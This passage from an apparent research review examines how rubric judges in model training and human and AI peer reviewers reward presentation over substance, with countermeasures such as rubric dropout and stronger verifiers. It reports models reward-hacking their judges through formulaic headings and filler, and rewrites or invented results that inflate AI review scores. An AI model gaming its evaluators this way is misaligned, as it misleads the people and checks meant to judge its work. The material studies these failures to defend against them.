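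Another weakness is that scores on separate criteria are usually added up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can then make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones, as with the earlier answer that had the wrong dose of sodium bicarbonate. The paper considers grouping criteria so that an answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. If the dose and the calculation formed one group, a correct calculation would earn nothing without the right dose. However, an answer with the right dose and no calculation would also lose credit for the dose.

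### Stronger verifiers and earlier stopping

A stronger verifier is the simplest countermeasure, and it helped in both areas that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. When GPT-5.4 scored answers without the rubric, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But accurate verifiers cost more, and even training with the strong one left answers worse on average than the original model's.

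Letting the judge reason before it gives a verdict also helps somewhat. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models with small judges and had a much larger model evaluate the results. When the judges didn't reason, the models' real performance fell to a very low level while their rewards rose. Reasoning judges led to a higher peak in real performance and a smaller decline afterward.

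Developers could also stop training before the damage becomes serious. They can't use the weak verifier's scores to decide when, because those kept rising after the panel's had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without a reminder. With the weak verifier, it stopped shrinking around when the panel's scores peaked. The two measures had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run.

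This method needs no panel, but it relies on the same rubric, so it can't detect harm from missing criteria. In the medical run with the strong verifier, it indicated progress until near the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Changing the rubric during training

A model trained on a fixed rubric can gain reward from shortcuts because the same criteria count at every step, and many of them are generic. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies "well-organized" whatever the answer contains. To counter this, they leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair.

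They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tracked the models' progress on other sets of questions with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Best score from stronger judge | Average score, steps 400–600 | Criteria wrongly credited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
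| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropping criteria barely changed the best score in medicine and raised it a little in science. It mostly slowed the decline that followed, though in science the model still lost 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 with the full rubric. Results for smaller models were mixed. Dropping half the criteria didn't improve the smallest model in medicine, and dropping 60% made the 8-billion-parameter model slightly worse there, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover the whole answer.

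Dropping rubric criteria during training seems to work at least partly by changing the form of answers. Late in training on the full science rubrics, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one reached the length limit. With half the medical criteria dropped, answers met 44.0% of the context-awareness criteria, compared with 31.3% with the full rubric, while the share of communication criteria they met hardly differed.

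Dropping criteria during training works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria ask for clear organisation and training drops each independently half the time, both are absent at only a quarter of the steps. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to half, and it improved the stronger judge's scores for all three model sizes. A method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, scoring 27.0% in medicine compared with 28.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that this method may concentrate training on the criteria that the model is learning to exploit.

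Dropout can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubrics before training, which could complement dropout. Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, instead revises the rubric during training. Based on the model's recent answers, it rewords criteria that the judge applies too loosely. For example, "considers the patient's location" would become "asks for the patient's location". Each revision must improve agreement with a reference panel and keep the original meaning. The method also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model fails most often.

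For each criterion, the judge in MetaRubric scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three scores counts, so an answer that only claims to meet a criterion should score low on it. This rule could also lead to more good answers being rejected. If each of the three checks wrongly failed 5% of good answers, independently of the others, about 14% of good answers would fail at least one.

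Fan and Yoon tested MetaRubric on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, so the results don't depend on another judge's judgment. Three models were 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points more accurate with MetaRubric than with ordinary GRPO and a fixed rubric. However, other versions of the training algorithm achieved most of this improvement without adapting the rubric. MetaRubric beat the best of them by 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points. Each set-up was trained only once, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

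Parts of the method mattered more on HealthBench's hardest questions. Keeping the rubric's wording and weights fixed lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 3.2 points, and removing the checks for content and evidence lowered it by 1.2. Fan and Yoon also trained a new model on the final rubric from the start. It scored 9.0, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. The revisions seem to have helped because they responded to the model's mistakes at the time, so a developer couldn't simply reuse the finished rubric to train the next model.

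## Peer review by people

Scientific peer review tests form filters with better-qualified judges than most training experiments use. Referees are experts who usually spend much longer on each text than a paid rater does. They still judge mainly from the text, but some of their judgments can be checked later, for example when someone carries out a proposed experiment. Researchers can also plant errors in a manuscript and count how many the referees notice.

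Most studies of referees measure a paper's reception through its scores, acceptance or citations. Reception is a noisy guide to quality. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has had separate groups review the same papers. According to *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025), the decision on 16% to 23% of papers depended on which group reviewed them. Reception is an even weaker guide to correctness, since referees also care about novelty and importance.

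### Planted errors

The most direct way to study false passes is to put known mistakes into a paper. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) did this in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the team made these papers by weakening articles that journals had already accepted, so the altered versions probably still read like publishable research.

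Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. If each of three reviewers found a random 29% of the errors, together they would find about 64%. They would probably find fewer, because reviewers tend to notice the same errors. In all three papers, reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial allocates patients to treatments.

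One serious error can be enough to reject a paper, so these averages aren't false pass rates. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had noticed the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers who read more carefully may have been more likely both to notice it and to recommend rejection.

Two other experiments had similar results. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study by Godlee, Gale and Martyn, in which no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* mentions an experiment in which 68% of reviewers failed to notice that a fictitious manuscript's results didn't support its conclusions. The second result is more worrying for anyone relying on people to judge arguments, because the reviewers could have found the problem by comparing the results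 with the conclusions.

Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that it may help them find slightly more errors. Emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely authors reported their research. A checklist is a kind of rubric, so this is some evidence that giving a judge a list of criteria does little by itself.

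Planted errors measure correctness directly, since the researchers know what is wrong. But these experiments didn't vary how well the papers were written, so reviewers might have missed just as many errors in clumsy papers, or more.

### Padding and meaningless mathematics

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether a review's form alone can sway experts. They took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022 and made each one longer without adding information, for example by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions. The average length rose from 268 to 755 words.

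The team then randomly gave 458 researchers either the original or the padded version of one review, along with the paper it was about. None of them had reviewed that paper. The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average, and the originals 3.73. If we pick one rating of each version of a review at random and break ties by coin toss, the padded version wins 64% of the time.

The evaluators also rated four specific criteria on five-point scales, and padding raised all four scores. It added 0.83 points for coverage, 0.37 for constructiveness, 0.31 for how well the review supported its judgements and 0.25 for understanding of the paper. Coverage meant dealing with "all the required aspects", but the padding added no new ones. The judge models in the rubric experiments similarly gave credit for content that wasn't there.

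Interpreting this trial requires no assumption about which reviews were right, because two versions of a review with the same content should get about the same score, or the padded one a lower score for wasting time. But there were only ten reviews, the evaluators were volunteers, and their ratings had no consequences. Padding is also surface style, so the result doesn't show that definitions or stated tests mislead referees in the same way.

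Goldberg and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from the reviews themselves. Their model divides each score into the review's quality, the evaluator's general leniency and everything else. For evaluators with no connection to the paper, the variances of these parts are in the ratio 1 to 0.44 to 1.47, so quality accounts for about 34% of the variation. The equivalent figure for reviews of papers at NeurIPS 2014 is about 45%. Both figures may be too high, because the model treats whatever evaluators agree on as quality, including length if they all favour long reviews.

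*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested a feature that looks more like rigour, an equation. Eriksson showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one on food-sharing among foragers and one on how a criminal record affects job seekers. One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, had an extra sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation made no sense in either abstract. Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

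| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The equation raised ratings mostly among people less likely to be able to check it. The effect was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read fewer. Eriksson also cites a 2008 experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience made psychological explanations more satisfying to laypeople but not to neuroscientists.

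The participants weren't referees. Eriksson recruited them through an online marketplace and paid them 50 cents each, and only 12% had a PhD. The groups also differed in ways other than mathematical training, which could explain the pattern. Still, the pattern fits the results on assertive answers, where tone mattered most to people who couldn't easily check the facts. A referee who is an expert on a paper's subject but not on its statistics may be in the same position as Eriksson's social scientists.

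### Research ideas before and after the experiments

A research proposal contains an argument but no results, so reviewers can judge it only by how promising it looks. An earlier study found that experts rated a language model's research ideas above those of human researchers. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) checked whether the ideas were still better after someone had tried them.

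Forty-three researchers each received a randomly assigned idea on a topic of their choice, without being told where it came from. Nineteen ideas came from experts and 24 from a system that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Fifty-eight experts, who also didn't know the source of each idea, then reviewed the papers and code. The table compares the ideas' average scores out of 10 before and after the researchers carried them out.

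| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with so few projects, that difference could be due to chance. The difference is significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but this probably overstates the evidence because reviews of the same project aren't independent.

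Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." Afterwards, almost all considered the actual results. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics and heavy computing requirements, which they had mostly overlooked in the proposals.

Reviewers can give a proposal credit for a test that nobody has run yet. For example, an AI idea about adapting a model's answers to different cultures included a study in which native speakers would rate the answers, and a reviewer of the proposal thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea replaced the native speakers with an AI judge, and a later reviewer complained that there was no human evaluation. Researchers made the same kind of replacement in six of the 24 AI ideas and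 none of the human ones, because the AI system tended to propose studies that were too expensive. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the conclusions, so unaffordable tests explain only a small part of the drop.

The final scores are still opinions, but the reviewers could see results. Si and colleagues didn't vary how the ideas were written, so they can't say how much of the initial advantage came from presentation. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far behind current models, and a newer system might propose ideas that hold up better. The reviewers' trouble judging untested ideas is less likely to have gone away. Scores from before and after the ideas were tested were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

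### Complex writing before and after language models

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether good writing becomes less informative once language models make it easy to produce. The study collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 676,000 from SSRN (social science, law and the humanities) and 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology).

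To identify AI-assisted papers, the team took abstracts from before 2023 and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They then looked for newer abstracts whose words resembled the rewritten versions more than the originals. They measured writing complexity by reversing the Flesch Reading Ease score, which gives

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

In this formula, adding a tenth of a syllable to the average word raises the score about as much as adding eight words to every sentence. The score therefore measures surface style, not whether a claim is well-posed or falsifiable.

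For preprints posted from 2023 onwards, Kusumegi and colleagues checked whether a journal or conference had published them by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI assistance, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. This reversal appeared in all three archives, remained after the team adjusted for field and month, and also appeared with other measures, including syllables per word and promotional language. To the extent that publication measures quality, complex writing had gone from weak evidence in a paper's favour to weak evidence against it.

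The team repeated the analysis on all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, another machine learning conference, using scores from about 28,000 referee reports instead of publication as the measure. The pattern was the same. This check includes rejected papers and doesn't depend on how long a journal takes to publish.

After they first appeared to use AI, authors also posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The increase was 43% to 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. One would expect this difference if language models mainly make it easier to write in English. The increase also gives referees more papers to screen just as one of their shortcuts is failing.

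Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak science. Their data better support the narrower claim that complexity no longer predicts referees' verdicts as it used to. Publication and review scores are both verdicts by referees, who may be responding to the style itself. In interviews for *You Cannot Sound Like GPT* (2025), a study of computer science publishing, reviewers said they now treat a ChatGPT style as a clue to who the author is. If reviewers mark papers down for that style, the most ChatGPT-like papers will do worst even if the research is equally good.

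The method of detecting AI use could also produce a reversal. It relies on abstracts and misses authors who heavily rewrite the model's text, so the AI-assisted group contains mostly authors who kept the model's wording. Within that group, the most complex abstracts may come from those who edited least, and they might be less careful in their research too. As the team acknowledges, authors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the data can't separate these explanations. The papers also date from when models were much weaker than they are now.

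*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that AI-assisted writing is a mark of weak work. The researchers analysed 69,209 health informatics articles, using a trained classifier to identify AI assistance. The AI-assisted articles cited more references on a wider range of topics, and more of their first authors worked in countries where English isn't the main language. The AI-assisted articles also appeared in journals with a higher average impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. They received about as many citations as other recent articles over equal periods after publication.

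The two results are compatible. Kusumegi and colleagues compared simple with complex writing among AI-assisted papers, which doesn't show whether those papers are worse on average than others. Feng and colleagues studied only published articles, so their sample excluded any weak manuscripts that referees had rejected. They also point out that citations and impact factors measure recognition, not scientific quality.

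### Bold abstracts

Another problem with counting long words or promotional phrases is that authors with strong results have good reason to sound confident. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, tried to separate confident style from strong results in 8,485 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. For each paper, a language model wrote 30 new abstracts from the same methods and results, in styles ranging from very cautious to very bold. A judge model then decided whether the original abstract made stronger claims than each new one. The more of these comparisons the original won, the higher its score for rhetorical strength. On 69 pairs of abstracts, the judge model agreed with the majority of human raters 88% of the time.

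Rhetorical strength had almost no correlation with referees' scores (−0.015). By this definition, an abstract that stresses its limitations and uncertainties is rhetorically weak, so the result also suggests that referees don't reward or punish cautious abstracts much. That doesn't fit easily with the finding about promotional language, possibly because Qiu and colleagues compared each abstract with others about the same results, while a count of promotional words partly reflects how good the results are.

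Papers with bolder abstracts did receive more citations after review. One extra point of rhetorical strength, on a scale from about −5 to 5, was associated with about 25 more citations, after adjusting for referees' scores, year and subfield. One extra point in the average referee's score was associated with about 89 more. Qiu and colleagues suggest that referees read the whole paper, while many other readers see little more than the abstract. If so, a judge can resist bold wording by reading further. But authors who write boldly may also promote their papers more in other ways, which could explain some of the extra citations.

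The average boldness of abstracts rose sharply after 2023. AI wrote an estimated 20.9% of the text in the tenth of 2024 and 2025 papers with the boldest abstracts, compared with 9.0% in the tenth with the most cautious abstracts. Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the rise to AI writing tools, partly because the language model was less able to write cautious abstracts than bold ones.

### The same research in better or worse English

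Researchers who don't write well in English may have correct results and still fail a filter based on form. In *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?* (2021), human reviewers gave papers by non-native speakers much lower scores for clarity than papers by native speakers, but similar scores for most other qualities. This suggests that reviewers can separate the writing from the research, but papers by the two groups could differ in other ways.

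Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, ran an experiment that changed only the language of four abstracts about language and communication research. They made a second version of each abstract by having people translate it into Chinese and back, then corrected any changes to the content. One version mentions "bilingual children" and the other "bilingual child", for example, but both are easy to understand. Scholars rated the scientific quality of each abstract on a five-point scale, without any information about its author.

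The abstracts in non-standard English got lower ratings, with odds of a higher rating about a quarter of those for standard English. The estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval roughly 7% to 99%) and only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). Because of a survey mistake, half the participants saw all four abstracts in standard English. Only 53 people rated any abstracts, and only 37 rated all four. Other analyses pointed in the same direction but mostly weren't significant. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, and they didn't test whether readers understood both versions equally well.

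A later experiment, *Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023), gives firmer evidence. It used 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand, most of whom weren't native English speakers. Two professional editors spent about six hours in total on each paper, mainly on the title, abstract and introduction, and the students checked that the meaning hadn't changed. Thirty economists then judged ten papers each, five original and five edited. None of them saw both versions of a paper, and only six guessed that the study was about writing.

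Editing raised the economists' ratings of overall quality by 0.4 points on an 11-point scale and made them 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept a paper for a conference. The effect was larger for papers that were badly written to begin with.

The economists typically spent four and a half minutes on a paper. That is realistic for choosing conference talks or for an editor's first look at a submission, but a full review might depend less on the writing. Feld and colleagues found only one earlier experiment of this kind, by Armstrong in 1980, and it had the opposite result, with better writing making experts rate papers lower. But it used only the conclusion sections of four management papers, and Armstrong did the editing alone.

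The editors followed a guideline that favoured using simple words and keeping nouns close to their verbs. This probably made the papers less complex, and their ratings went up. But Kusumegi and colleagues found that, among papers written without AI, complex ones were more likely to be published. If both results are right, referees may have favoured the complex papers because their ideas were better and more complicated, rather than because they liked complex writing.

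The guideline also told editors to "Remove hedging", except where a qualification was needed to prevent misunderstanding. Feld and colleagues changed many things at once, so we can't tell from their experiment whether removing hedges helped. But writers who follow this advice may remove some doubts that a judge would want to know about.

Editing may also help referees rather than bias them, since an economist with four minutes may find the real contribution sooner in a well-written paper and so judge it more accurately. Feld and colleagues can't tell whether this happened, because nobody knows which of the 30 papers were right. Researchers could find out by combining language editing with planted errors. Each referee would receive one of four versions of a paper, sound or flawed and well or badly written. If editing raised acceptance of the sound version much more than that of the flawed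 one, good writing would be helping referees judge. If it raised both equally, referees would accept more sound papers but just as many more flawed ones.

Hiding authors' names is a common remedy for language bias, and ASM's *Linguistic Bias and the Science Lost in Translation* recommends it as a partial solution. It doesn't remove clues to an author's language background from the text. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues gave reviewers no names, and reviewers in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT* described guessing authors' language background from their writing and linking it to the quality of the research. AI writing tools can hide some of these clues, but authors in that study said they now also have to remove signs of ChatGPT.

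### Rejected papers that became influential

Journals don't normally track the papers they reject, but in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2015), Siler, Lee and Bero tracked manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. Bloom (2014), in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, names the journals as Annals of Internal Medicine, the BMJ and The Lancet. Siler and colleagues compared the eventual citation counts of accepted manuscripts with those of rejected manuscripts that were published elsewhere.

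The journals' judgements were informative on average. In a sample of 1,008 manuscripts, those with lower scores from referees later received fewer citations, according to *分析科学同行评审的有效性* (2015), the Chinese Academy of Sciences' summary of the study. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review also received fewer citations than those sent to referees. But the journals rejected all of the 14 most cited manuscripts, 12 of them without review.

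Leading journals reject most submissions, so some of these rejections would happen by chance. If the journals accepted one manuscript in fifteen and their decisions had nothing to do with future citations, they would reject all 14 about 38% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with editors being no better than chance at recognising the very best papers, even though they could recognise good ones. Publication in a famous journal also tends to attract citations, which should have made the accepted papers look better.

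These rejections weren't necessarily mistakes. Some of the manuscripts may have suited specialist journals better, and authors may have improved them afterward. Citations measure influence, and a wrong paper can be influential. The study is also weak evidence about form, because the 14 manuscripts may have been well written and been rejected for being unusual. And it couldn't include correct papers that were never published, which are probably the ones most like the clumsy answer to the ice puzzle.

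*Peer review effectiveness* (2016), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, suggests that methods that raise the average quality of published work may also screen out more unconventional or outstanding work. This can happen without any bias. Suppose every conventional paper gets 10 citations, while an unconventional one has a 10% chance of getting 80 and otherwise gets none. The unconventional papers average 8 citations, so an editor who wants the highest average will reject them all, including the 10% that would have received 80.

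## Peer review by AI models

Language models now write many of the reviews that researchers receive. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detection tool classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. ICLR 2026 let reviewers use AI to write their reviews, while NeurIPS 2025 prohibited it. ICML 2026 flagged about 1% of its reviews for breaking a no-AI rule that the reviewers had agreed to follow.

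Some conferences supply AI reviews themselves. According to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls et al., 2026), the AI conference AAAI attached an AI review to each of 22,977 papers in 2026, and the committee members who decided on those papers could read the reviews.

Before submitting a paper, an author can easily try ten versions of it on a language model, but not on the human referees who will judge it. If an AI reviewer slightly favors some kinds of wording, authors can find and exploit that bias, much as models in training exploited their judges.

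### The same research in bolder or more cautious words

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI reviewers' scores depend on presentation. They took 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper in twelve ways, by turning one of six features of its presentation up or down. Versions that changed all six features at once brought the total to 4,080 rewrites. Five models then rated the originals and the rewrites on a scale up to 10, where 6 means an acceptable paper.

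The table shows the average change from the original paper's score.

| Feature | Turned up | Turned down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty (assertive or cautious) | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Scope of the claims (broad or narrow) | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complex vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

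Emphasis on evidence, novelty and scope mattered most. Papers with more emphasis on their evidence scored 6 or higher more often than papers with less, by 13 percentage points. The gap was 12 points for novelty and 9 for scope. Complex vocabulary, which had changed from a good sign to a bad one in human peer review, made almost no difference.

The AI reviewers tended to mark down papers that made narrower claims. For both novelty and scope, cautious claims lowered scores by about twice as much as bold claims raised them. Suppose an author has tested a method on three datasets. "The method helps on these three datasets" is more likely to be true than "the method helps language models", because it claims less, and it tells readers exactly what the author checked. A filter meant to encourage careful claims should favour the narrower one.

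The AI reviewers also gave separate marks for soundness, contribution and presentation. In most cases, the overall score moved more closely with the marks for contribution and soundness than with the mark for presentation, which suggests that the reviewers were not only penalising weak presentation. Li and colleagues conclude that the models seem to treat confident wording as a sign of scientific merit.

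The five reviewers generally agreed on which version of a paper was better, but not on whether rewriting helped. Averaged over all twelve kinds of rewrite, Claude Sonnet 5 scored the new versions about 0.2 points below the originals, and GPT-5 mini scored them about 0.1 points above. Under the standard reviewing prompt, cautious claims of novelty lowered scores by about 0.4 points with GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash but by less than 0.1 with GPT-5.5. The experiment doesn't explain these differences, but size may be one reason, since larger judges also tended to handle hedges better in EMBER. The gap between bold and cautious versions was also generally wider when Opus 4.8 did the rewriting than when GPT-5.5 did.

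A paper's first score also predicted how its score would change after a rewrite. Under the standard prompt, papers that an AI reviewer first scored from 1 to 3 gained 1.05 points on average when a rewrite emphasised their evidence, while those first scored from 8 to 10 lost 0.19. Some of this would probably happen without any rewriting. Every score is partly luck, so a paper with an unusually low score will tend to score higher next time. An author who rewrites a paper after a harsh AI review may therefore credit the new wording for a rise that the old version would also have received in a second review.

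### Did the rewrites keep the content the same?

Li and colleagues only partly enforced their rule that rewrites must preserve the content. They used software to check that the citations, labels, code, bibliography and most equations stayed the same, but for tables, captions and the discussion of results, they only instructed the rewriting models to keep the methods, numbers and meaning. Some versions may therefore differ in substance.

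This matters most for the result on evidence. A rewrite that plays down a method's advantages might obscure the comparison that made the paper convincing, and a reviewer who can't find that comparison has a good reason to lower the score. A narrower claim covers less, so a reviewer could reasonably see it as a smaller contribution. The penalty for modest claims of novelty is harder to justify, because how new a method is doesn't depend on how the paper describes it.

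No people reviewed the rewritten papers. Human referees might react to the bold and cautious versions as the AI reviewers did, although in the study by Qiu, Chen and Li, human referees' scores had almost no correlation with the boldness of abstracts.

### Why a stricter prompt didn't help

Li and colleagues tested a strict prompt that required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the AI reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. With this prompt, the average score of the rewritten papers fell by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93, but the gap between the bold and cautious versions didn't shrink.

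| Gap between the two versions | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Novelty | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Scope | 0.42 | 0.43 |

If anything, the average gaps grew, but Li and colleagues found no consistent pattern across reviewers. The strict prompt mostly lowered scores overall. The papers stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the two prompts.

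One likely reason is that the instruction works only if the model can separate presentation from substance. If assertive wording raises a model's estimate of a paper's novelty, the model can follow the instruction and still give the paper a higher score.

Whether strictness helps depends on how a conference makes its decisions. If it accepts the best quarter of papers, taking 1.36 points off every score doesn't change which papers get in. If it accepts every paper that scores at least 6, the strict prompt will reduce false passes but increase false rejections, and cautious authors will still be at a disadvantage.

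### Rewriting papers for a higher score

Authors who want a higher score can increase all six features at once. When Opus 4.8 rewrote papers this way, scores rose by 0.29 points under the standard prompt and 0.46 under the strict one. A second pass raised these gains to 0.41 and 0.62, and a third added little. GPT-5.5's first pass raised scores by less than 0.05 points under either prompt. Showing the rewriting model an AI review of its draft worked no better on average than having it rewrite the paper again without one.

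Baumann and colleagues call this sort of rewriting "paper laundering". They chose 60 ICLR 2026 papers at random, gave a language model each paper with an AI review of it, and asked it to rewrite the paper. Nobody ran new experiments. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriter and reviewer, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and each paper cost about 25 cents to rewrite. Luck in the first scores can't easily explain this rise, because the team didn't select papers that had scored badly. Li and colleagues also cite a June 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which found that changes to presentation alone can raise AI review scores.

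The laundered papers contained more words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust", but also more hedges, such as "may" and "suggests". The added hedges don't necessarily conflict with the penalty for caution, because a paper can add "may" to minor remarks while making its main claims bolder. The experiment didn't test hedges separately. Some rewrites also added interpretations that the papers' results didn't support, so part of the 0.45 points may be a reward for invented content.

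Baumann and colleagues also found that AI scores correlated only weakly with human scores (0.15), and more strongly with the scores of other AI reviewers (0.49). A second AI reviewer is therefore a less independent check than it appears. The models' comments were repetitive too. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

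Baumann and colleagues compared how well human and AI review scores predicted acceptance for 8,015 ICLR papers that had both. If we pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the accepted paper has the higher human score 82% of the time and the higher AI score 71% of the time. This comparison favours human reviewers, because the people who decided which papers to accept had read the human reviews. It doesn't show which scores better reflect research quality.

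### High scores for invented results

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference at which AI systems both write and review papers. Their research system wrote papers on the same topics as 100 real ICLR submissions. Running every experiment would have been too expensive, so the system made up plausible results. The team capped each claimed improvement at the size of the one in the matching human paper.

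A 2026 revision of the study used newer models as reviewers. They accepted the papers with made-up results more often than the real ones.

| Reviewer | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted | AI papers' average advantage (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 56% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 71% | 0.14 |

These are basic false passes, since no experiment supports the papers' claims. But a reader with only the text can't easily tell that a plausible number is invented, and human referees would probably accept some of these papers too.

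The team asked people to compare the papers in the 15 pairs where the AI reviewers had most favoured the AI paper. Without knowing who wrote which, people preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the AI paper in 10. The AI reviewers were most likely to be wrong about these pairs, so people would probably disagree with them less on the rest.

The AI reviewers in this study agreed with human scores better than those of Baumann and colleagues did, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.59. But the team calculated these correlations on 50 clearly rejected and 50 clearly accepted papers, and agreement is easier when borderline papers are left out.

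### Papers about limitations

Some human-written papers in the simulation kept getting low scores through six rounds of review, even though a language model revised them after each round. Most of these papers examined problems with AI models, such as bias or weaknesses that let users get around safety training. ICLR's human reviewers had given them average scores of 4.5 to 6.5, and the conference had accepted several.

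To check whether the papers about limitations were worse, the team paired each one with a paper that proposed a new method and had the same human score. The AI reviewers scored the papers about limitations 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. This bias is worrying for AI safety, which depends on research into how models fail.

Writing about the failures of AI models is different from admitting the weaknesses of one's own study, though, so this comparison doesn't directly measure how such admissions affect scores. Tone may matter as well as topic. Human papers with more negative words in their abstracts got lower scores, while AI-written papers, which kept a positive tone throughout, tended to score higher when they had more of these words. The team suspects that models favour positive text because of their training.

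More direct evidence comes from a 2024 study, described by Leysen and colleagues, in which AI reviews repeated authors' stated limitations far more often than human reviews did. An author who lists five weaknesses may therefore get a review listing the same five, while a less candid author leaves the reviewer to find them. Repeating a limitation isn't necessarily a mistake, since it may be the paper's most important flaw. But a reviewer who finds few problems independently will tend to judge candid authors more harshly.

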